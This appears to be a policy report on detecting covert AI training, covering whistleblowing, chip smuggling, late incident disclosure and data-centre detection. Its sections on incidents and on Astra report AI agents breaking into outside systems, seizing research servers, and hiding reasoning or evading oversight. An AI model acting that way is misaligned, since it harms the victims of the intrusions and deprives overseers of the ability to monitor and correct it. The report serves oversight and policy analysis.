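| Worked for the organisation that did wrong | at least 90% |
| Acted at least partly for moral reasons | at least 87% |
| Bore a grudge | at least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
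| Reported first inside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report to an outsider | at least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their careers | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a clear end date lasted a median of three years and a mean of about seven. Two of them, which lasted 26 and 38 years, account for nearly half of the total time. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, so either many of them discovered it late or their first reports achieved nothing.

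Internal reports are a concern for a regulator because an employee who reports an illegal training run to a manager may be warning the person who ordered it. Volkswagen's engineers took their doubts to their superiors, to no effect.

These figures describe famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. This probably explains why so few sought anonymity, since journalists can tell a better story about someone with a name. Selecting successful reports also causes a more serious problem, because it leaves out colleagues who said nothing. If 87 per cent of those colleagues had moral motives too, the same share as among the whistleblowers, then moral motives do not explain who reports. Beri and Baker looked for information on silent colleagues but found too little to publish. The sample is also small. Even if the lists were representative of all whistleblowers, 26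 moral motives out of 30 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 69 to 96 per cent.

The same problem affects the evidence on fear. All 30 reported, though at least 43 per cent feared retaliation and at least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act. The sample excludes people who stayed silent out of fear, so it probably understates how much fear matters.

Beri and Baker cite *Whistle blowers experiences in fraud litigation against pharmaceutical companies*, a study based on interviews with 26 people who had reported fraud by drug companies. The three leading motives the interviewees gave were integrity, justice and altruism. They could collect 15 to 25 per cent of whatever the government recovered, and the study puts total recoveries from such lawsuits at more than $9 billion between 1996 and 2005. Most still described their motives in moral terms, though people who have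 collected a reward have an obvious reason to describe them that way. Half reported health problems caused by stress.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Before studying Arthur Andersen's former clients, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) investigated who exposes corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* examined all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It started from the frauds and then identified who had exposed each one, so the sample includes cases that no employee reported.

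In the version published in 2010, employees account for about 17 per cent of detections, the media and industry regulators for 13 per cent each, auditors for 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, for 7 per cent. People with a formal duty to find fraud therefore found less of it than people who came across it in their work. But the employees' share is far below their share of the tips in the fraud examiners' survey, which mostly covered theft from employers. Employees seem more willing to report a colleague for stealing from the company than to report the company for cheating outsiders.

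In 82 per cent of the cases where a named employee reported wrongdoing, that person lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties as a result.

The study also compared industries where the law pays whistleblowers with industries where it does not. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered. The Act matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent elsewhere.

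Rewards probably explain part of that difference, but healthcare is unusual in other ways. Nurses and billing clerks see the false claims themselves, and many belong to professions with their own ethical codes. Lawsuit records also show who started the case, while the data may not credit an employee who quietly calls a journalist.

### What rewards and leniency change

A reward can also deter violations that nobody would have reported. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, by Leder-Luis, examines this effect in Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people. He used large samples of medical bills to estimate how much Medicare would have spent on the treatments involved in several successful whistleblower lawsuits without the lawsuits. By his estimate, deterrence saved nearly $19 billion, about ten times the $1.9 billion in settlements, at low cost to the government.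 Because he chose successful lawsuits, the ratio does not apply to an average one. He could measure the change because Medicare holds a record of every bill, but no regulator has comparable records of training runs.

The usual incentive to report a cartel is a leniency programme, which spares or reduces punishment for the first participant to come forward. The United States made its programme much more generous in 1993. In a 2009 paper, the economist Nathan Miller studied the effect using 20 years of American cartel prosecutions. Discoveries jumped at first and later fell below their old level, the pattern expected if leniency helped the authorities find existing cartels and also discouraged new ones, leaving fewer to find. Using a model, Miller estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62 per cent and cut the formation of cartels by 59 per cent. Both figures depend on the model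 because nobody can observe undetected cartels directly.

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the researchers see every cartel. In a 2012 paper, Maria Bigoni, Sven-Olof Fridolfsson, Chloé Le Coq and Giancarlo Spagnolo had pairs of participants act as competing firms and set prices over many rounds. Each pair could choose to discuss prices first, but pairs that did risked discovery and a fine. Fines alone reduced the number of cartels, but those that formed charged higher prices. Leniency for participants who reported deterred more cartels, although the remaining ones became more stable. When participants who reported also received a reward, prices fell to the competitive level.

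In an earlier experiment by Jose Apesteguia, Martin Dufwenberg and Reinhard Selten (2007), however, a bonus for reporting worked no better than leniency alone. Groups of three set prices only once in that experiment, so the effect of rewards may depend on whether the partners expect to deal with each other again. No participant in either experiment risked a career by reporting.

A covert training run inside one company has no rival partners who could report each other, but a company that rented out the chips or a contractor that prepared the data could apply for leniency if it had knowingly taken part. Leniency could also cover individual employees, like the amnesty in Ercole's model of hospital staff.

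Whistleblower rewards usually depend on the size of the penalty. The SEC pays 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions it collects, which on a fine of $600 million would be $60 million to $180 million. That is a large sum even in the AI industry, where OpenAI's Sam Altman claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage if fines are modest, because they may be giving up very lucrative careers. But a percentage gives them nothing if the punishment is a prison sentence or the deletion of the model, so a law that relied on those penalties would need a separate fund for rewards.

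Smaller rewards are sometimes enough. The engineer who photographed the pipe on the Caribbean Princess handed over his evidence years before an American court awarded him $1 million, one-fortieth of the company's penalty.

### False reports and late ones

Rewards also attract worthless reports. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people, or about one award for every 530 tips. The rest were not necessarily lies, because many tips are too vague to use and an award often relates to a tip from years before. Critics of the programme say that 30 to 50 employees sort these tips, which would be at least 500 each per year.

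Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little harm to compliance unless they succeed. Under Becker's rule, a $4 billion gain with a 25 per cent risk of punishment calls for a penalty above $16 billion. If false reports also give honest firms a 10 per cent risk of the same punishment, obeying the law reduces the risk by only 15 percentage points, and the penalty has to exceed about $27 billion. An office that checks its tips properly can therefore tolerate many false ones. Leder-Luis's finding that the Medicare lawsuits cost the government little is consistent with this, but he studied cases that had merit.

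The risk that employees will delay reporting is harder to dismiss for AI. Suppose an employee will receive 20 per cent of a penalty that grows from $500 million to $1 billion if the violation continues for another year. Reporting now earns $100 million. If there is a 15 per cent chance that someone else exposes the violation first, waiting earns $170 million on average. With a fixed reward of $100 million, waiting would earn only $85 million on average, so the employee would do better to report now.

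Existing programmes have partial remedies for delay. The SEC can cut an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably, and under the False Claims Act only the first person to sue can normally collect. Beri and Baker's data can't show how well such rules work, because only four of their 30 whistleblowers used a procedure that could have paid them. A delay of a few months would matter little in a fraud that lasts for years, but a training run could finish in that time.

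Another objection is that payment might weaken moral motives. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier, who reviewed experiments and found conflicting evidence on this, but also that rewards make people more likely to report overall.

### Legal protection for AI staff

None of the laws that now protect AI whistleblowers pays a reward.

| Law or bill | Status | Whom it covers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier law | In force since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | None |
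| EU whistleblower directive | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers and contractors who report a breach | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Still a bill in November 2026 | Current and former staff and contractors of AI companies | None |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (US) | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | People who report smuggling of AI chips | 10–30% of the fine |

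California's law, as signed, protects these employees if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law itself to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. The law may not cover an engineer who only maintains the chips, but the state's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government. In Europe, the AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. An employee in San Francisco could report to it but might struggle to enforce European protections against an American employer.

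The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give staff a federal right to report AI-related violations of federal law and dangers that a company had failed to address. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026. If it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

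Another proposal, a draft from two House members, could weaken existing protection. It would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, one member's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized". California's whistleblower rules are part of its frontier law, so they could disappear unless Congress replaced them.

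Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worry AI staff are legal. This gap matters less for covert training, because exceeding a binding cap would be illegal. An employee who reported a breach to the authorities would therefore have a stronger legal position than one who warned that a lawful model was dangerous.

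### What AI staff have disclosed

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect". OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

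In one week of February 2026, researchers left both Anthropic and OpenAI, in OpenAI's case citing ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that some researchers saw a meaningful chance of AI wiping out humanity.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, became public on 1 October 2026. The Wall Street Journal's account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, begins with a leak on 1 September. The news site The Information reported that day that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". The company opened an investigation, and its security staff asked the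 three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, of being the leaker. They found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. Korbak had worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, when OpenAI let METR investigate an attack by OpenAI's AI agents. METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak says managers told him he had breached trust by dealing with an outsider through unapproved channels. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, but the company told the newspaper that the access itself was not the problem. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking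 any to The Information.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information. In its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It did not specify the breach, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't tell whether the firings were retaliation or ordinary enforcement of confidentiality. OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers in 2024 for alleged leaks, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*.

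The dispute may deter colleagues from speaking up, whoever is right. Korbak said his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, but he is a party to the dispute, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff.

Some people still spoke out despite the fear. On 24 November, less than two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, and researchers feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI told Axios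 that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

The sources were anonymous, and some may have worked outside the companies. Greg Casar, who had introduced the House bill to cap training, said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

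### Whether they would report a breach

The Axios report shows that people close to secret models will talk to a journalist about them, even soon after a company has searched phones for evidence of leaks. AI staff also know reporters and outside safety researchers, contacts that the Volkswagen engineers who stayed silent did not have. If a developer broke a cap that its own researchers considered essential, some of them would probably want to expose it.

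The sources described opinions, test results and the general power of the models, but someone reporting a breach would have to show how much compute a run had used, which means copying usage logs or chip records. That is riskier than a conversation, and the phone searches suggest how a company might look for the person responsible. Anyone who reported a run they had worked on might also be confessing to a crime, unlike the researchers who now warn about danger.

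The employees most likely to speak out may also be unaware of a breach. Many of those who have gone public worked on safety, and a developer planning an illegal run could keep safety staff away from it. The people who plan and operate the main training have the figures, but few of them have spoken publicly, and they may care less about the limit or have more to lose. Some safety researchers might still infer a breach if they later tested a model that seemed too capable for its declared size.

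Confidentiality rules could also lead employees to report to the wrong recipient. Employees who distrust their managers have tended to go to journalists and safety groups, but whistleblower laws mainly protect reports to public authorities. A regulator could make itself the easier choice by publicising an anonymous reporting channel, stating which records it needs and offering legal advice before an employee copies anything. It would need to tell cluster operators about the channel as much as safety researchers, because the operators are more likely to see the records that prove a breach.

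## Concealment and late disclosure in the AI industry

As of December 2026, there appears to be no proven case of a firm secretly training an AI model in breach of a binding limit. The lack of cases is weak evidence of developers' honesty, because no cap on training was in force. Any undiscovered breach would also be absent from the record.

Lawsuits about AI training tend to concern data. In October 2026, for example, USA Today Co. and its affiliated newspapers sued OpenAI, alleging that a dataset OpenAI built to train GPT-2 contained more than 160,000 entries from their websites. No court has yet tested these claims, according to The Legal 500's *AI Training Data, Copyright Risk And Commercial Liability* (2026). If they are true, OpenAI infringed the rights of private owners but did not exceed a limit set by a regulator.

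The AI industry cases closest to covert training involve other rules or no rule. Some chip smugglers have pleaded guilty. The dispute over xAI's power supply depends on how one reads the law. Several developers disclosed accidents late, but there is no proof that they meant to deceive.

### AI chips smuggled to China

The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. In 2025 and 2026 prosecutors brought several cases against people accused of evading that rule through intermediaries.

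The best-established case is Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty in October 2025, along with his company, Hao Global, to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They allegedly falsified the shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China to fund the scheme. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s. Working together, that many chips could reach the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in about two months, though Hsu's chips may never have been together in one data centre.

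The same investigation led to charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Prosecutors allege that buyers posed as customers in the United States or in countries to which the chips could be exported without a licence. They also allege that people working for Gong replaced Nvidia's labels in American warehouses with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. After the authorities detained some of the goods, Yuan allegedly helped to make up a story to get them released. These are accusations, unlike the facts that Hsu admitted.

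Prosecutors did not explain in their announcement how the investigation began. The earliest known intervention came on 24 February 2025, when Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The exports had begun about four months earlier, and the charges cover roughly three months after the stop.

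In a second, far larger case, prosecutors in New York in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, along with Ruei-Tsang Chang of its Taiwan office and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) describes the alleged scheme without naming Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, and that after the servers reached the company through Taiwan, a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

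The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. That sum would buy about 16,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under three weeks. (Some of the servers contained newer chips, which cost more and compute faster, so the conversion is rough.)

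To deceive Super Micro's own compliance staff, the defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working dummy servers where the real ones were supposed to be. They prepared some for a company audit in August 2025 and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies. An inspector who only counted boxes or read serial numbers could have been fooled, but switching on a few servers would have exposed the fraud.

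Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023 and the staging for the government inspection took place in December 2025. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. Sun's plea does not prove the allegations against either man. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

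Prosecutors also brought a smaller case in March 2026, accusing Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of trying to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand (MCAC, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, 2026).

### Whether Chinese developers trained on smuggled chips

The announcements do not name any developer that trained a model on the diverted chips. The closest they come is an allegation that Gong and Yuan conspired with employees of an unnamed AI technology company in China.

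In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of Nvidia's H100 chips and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get more. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. That December The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of the smuggling method the report described.

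DeepSeek reported in its 2024 paper on V3 that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, which contradicts the claim about H100s for at least that model. Outsiders with only the paper and the published weights cannot check which chips DeepSeek used, so the accusations remain unproven. Even if true, they would show a breach of US rules on supplying chips, not of a limit on training.

### Gas turbines at xAI's Memphis data centre

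Elon Musk's company xAI opened a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and ran it partly on gas turbines that had no air-pollution permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal campaign group, complained to the county health department that August. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

In April 2025 the group published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines at the site. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said only 15 were running. Later that month the group released thermal images showing 33 turbines giving off heat.

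xAI said its temporary turbines complied with all applicable laws. The health department said turbines needed no permit if they stayed in one place for less than 364 days, but the campaigners argued that no such exemption applied to turbines of this size. In July 2025 the department granted a permit for 15 turbines. In January 2026 the EPA issued a rule requiring permits for such turbines even for temporary use, but the rule did not settle whether xAI had broken the law in Memphis.

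The images are good evidence that more than 15 turbines were running when the aircraft passed over, but they are not evidence that xAI lied. The mayor gave the figure of 15 running turbines, and he may not have got it from the company. The turbines also stood in the open, where anyone flying over could count them. The case is therefore closer to an open dispute about a permit than to Volkswagen's software, although in both cases outsiders with instruments contradicted the official account.

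### Incidents that developers disclosed late

OpenAI and other developers have taken weeks or months to disclose some accidents involving their AI agents, but the July attack on Hugging Face became public quickly because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI announced this the next day, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

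OpenAI took longer to disclose that one of its models had posted its test results on GitHub. Transformer estimates the delay was at least ten weeks, during which the company publicly celebrated the model's achievements in mathematics without mentioning the incident. OpenAI had withdrawn the model from internal use until it could improve the safeguards, although no law required the withdrawal.

The law may not have required any disclosure either. Mackenzie Arnold, a specialist in AI law, wrote on X that even the Hugging Face attack did not seem to qualify as a reportable incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. If he is right, these delays violated no American duty to report AI incidents.

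In May 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. The test systems had live internet access, but the models had been told they were in a simulation. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular informed the developers in late July and later confirmed that all the breaches were part of the same issue. The four companies disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks. Google was last, confirming in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems.

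Because the announcements came separately, they looked like four independent failures. The contractor could see the common cause, but each client controlled its own disclosure. A regulator that received reports directly from testing contractors could have connected the failures in July.

OpenAI was also slow to inform the Australian government. One of its agents gained access to a government portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, ten to fifteen weeks after the access. It could have avoided only the delay after it learned of the access, which lasted between ten days and six weeks.

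California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since accused OpenAI of misleading the public more broadly. He opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued the company on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

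The state learned the higher number from OpenAI, so the difference between the two numbers does not show that OpenAI hid anything from the state. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* also notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state argues in its complaint that the extent of the problem is still unknown. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has been open about its efforts to fix the problem. No court has ruled on the claims.

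Outside investigators have also had limited access. Obsolete, a newsletter whose author opposes developing such AI at all, complains that OpenAI did not let them examine a later incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a cluster of the company's research servers. OpenAI had disclosed the incident, so the complaint is about missing detail. But a company that decides which events outsiders may investigate has some of the control that Princess's managers had over their internal investigators.

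### The technique behind OpenAI's Astra

The dispute over Astra is the closest of these cases in subject to covert training because it concerns how OpenAI built a model. It began with The Information's report *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which led OpenAI to investigate a leak.

A reasoning model normally writes out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reads them back before it continues. People can read them too, and OpenAI and outside investigators relied on them to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, in which the model runs part of its calculation several times before it writes anything. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that the results of those extra passes are numbers that people cannot read.

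Developers had informally avoided this kind of opacity. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere called readable reasoning a valuable but fragile aid to safety, and urged developers to consider how their design choices would affect it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author. The paper was not binding, but the safety writer Zvi Mowshowitz said OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to establish a taboo against such opacity, according to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026).

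*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, as saying that if the report was true, it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research group Redwood Research, was less sure about Astra itself, but worried that OpenAI could later increase the number of hidden passes until nobody could monitor the model's reasoning.

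*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reproduces a post in which Pachocki replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth is the number of calculation steps a model performs in sequence before it writes something. If a model with 100 layers runs 20 of them six times instead of once, its depth doubles from 100 to 200. If Astra's depth has increased only that much, Astra can do little more hidden reasoning per word than a model from 2023. Other OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

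Outsiders cannot check that figure because Astra's design is secret. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight, and that OpenAI regards this as an open research problem. The report supports the critics' concern, but it doesn't show that recurrent depth made the reasoning harder to monitor.

The technique broke no law, so OpenAI had no duty to tell a regulator about it. But the episode shows that a developer can make an important choice about training that outsiders learn of only through the press. Kahn also cites studies in which models with such loops matched ordinary ones while using 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Similar savings in training would make it even harder to infer training compute from a model's scores.

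### How quickly these cases came to light

Each interval in the table runs from the earliest known event to the first intervention or disclosure by someone outside the group responsible, or to the developer's own announcement.

| Case | Status | Time to exposure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu's chip exports | Proven by guilty pleas | About 4 months | Export agents stopped a shipment, for reasons not made public |
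| Super Micro servers | Admitted by one defendant, alleged against two | About 26 months to the government inspection | Not public |
| Memphis turbines | Legality disputed | About 2 months to a complaint, 10 to the thermal images | Campaigners and aerial images |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Disclosed | 5 days, and 10 to OpenAI's announcement | The victim |
| GitHub posting | Late | At least 10 weeks | OpenAI |
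| Breaches in Irregular's tests | Late | About 4 months for the last disclosure | The contractor, then each developer |
| Australian portal | Late | 10–15 weeks | OpenAI |
| Astra's technique | Lawful but disputed | Unknown | A press report |

The Super Micro scheme lasted about as long as ZTE's first concealment, which also took 26 months to come to light. Both schemes used another company to hide the real customer. ZTE's top managers ran its scheme, whereas Super Micro's compliance staff were allegedly among those deceived. Even an honest compliance department can miss the diversion of servers worth billions of dollars.

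The chip cases probably make smuggling schemes look shorter-lived than they are. The first broad American controls on AI chips date only from October 2022, so any scheme that lasts as long as Volkswagen's would still be running.

The accidents came to light within days or months, while the older corporate violations took years, partly because the agents left traces on other organisations' systems. But the AI developers had mostly not planned what happened, and they admitted it without facing a criminal charge for the act itself. Volkswagen and ZTE knew that the truth would bring heavy penalties, and both lied when regulators asked. A developer that takes ten weeks to report an embarrassing accident might take much longer to admit an illegal training run.

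Irregular's role most resembles that of General Electric, the contractor that kept its own records of inspections at Tokyo Electric. Irregular told its clients of the breaches about two months after they happened, but public disclosure still depended on each client.

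## Studies of how undeclared AI training could be detected

A developer could covertly train a model in a data centre the regulator does not know about, or in a known one while lying about what the chips were doing.

A regulated firm is more likely to lie about a known data centre than to build a secret one. It has bought chips under its own name, signed contracts for electricity and applied for building permits, and it needs most of that equipment for lawful work. Similarly, Volkswagen kept misleading regulators who could test its cars, and ZTE kept misleading the authorities after the FBI had searched its American offices. A secret site would be more useful to a government that wanted to cheat on an agreement with another government.

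### Which data centres outsiders can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the smallest data centre that each source of evidence can reveal.

A data centre is identifiable in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of building space but gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and removing it requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers at a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

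The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from a test of a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. But the largest of those four drew only 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

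Electricity records offer a separate check, if the power companies cooperate. AI chips in constant use draw a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also have steady loads, so the records can suggest which sites to visit but can't identify a training run.

The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's expectations for sites that nobody has tried to hide. They assume 1 kilowatt per chip, less than the 1.4 kilowatts assumed earlier. The third column is a separate calculation that again assumes the chips achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed.

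| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Satellite images | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 29 days | Cooling equipment usually gives it away | One of perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus other heavy users |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 290 days | Hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building | One of between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus other users |
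| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 8 years | Nothing distinctive | One of millions of businesses |

A single site that could reach the EU threshold within a month would probably be visible. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if someone deliberately hid it, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

Satellite images can also help check what a known company has announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites, Khazna's in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's in Memphis, with public statements about them. The images did not always match the companies' announcements. Such images can show construction progress, but not what the chips are computing.

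### Tracing chips through sales records

Sales records and other public documents have accounted for far more chips than satellite searches have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, partly because it looked only for the largest sites.

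Of the other 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The limit is very loose. A million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt, a hundred times the level at which satellite images become reliable. The missing chips are more likely spread across many sites, and most of their owners may not be concealing anything. The limit also depends on accurate production figures.

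For a regulator watching a known developer, the traced chips matter more than the missing ones. A leading developer's chips are probably among the 15.7 million traced chips, so the regulator could start with an independent estimate of how many the developer has. But the sales records don't show how the developer uses them, and the estimate may omit chips it rents from a cloud company, which are counted as the cloud company's.

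Smuggling shows how many chips can go unaccounted for under existing rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling, so it is uncertain. The documented part alone is about 60 times what Alan Hao Hsu's $160 million would have bought.

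New chips should be easier to follow than those already sold, because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. If that worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips mainly at the start, among those already sold. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department keep tracking chip sales and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor computing power.

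### Checking a known developer's declaration

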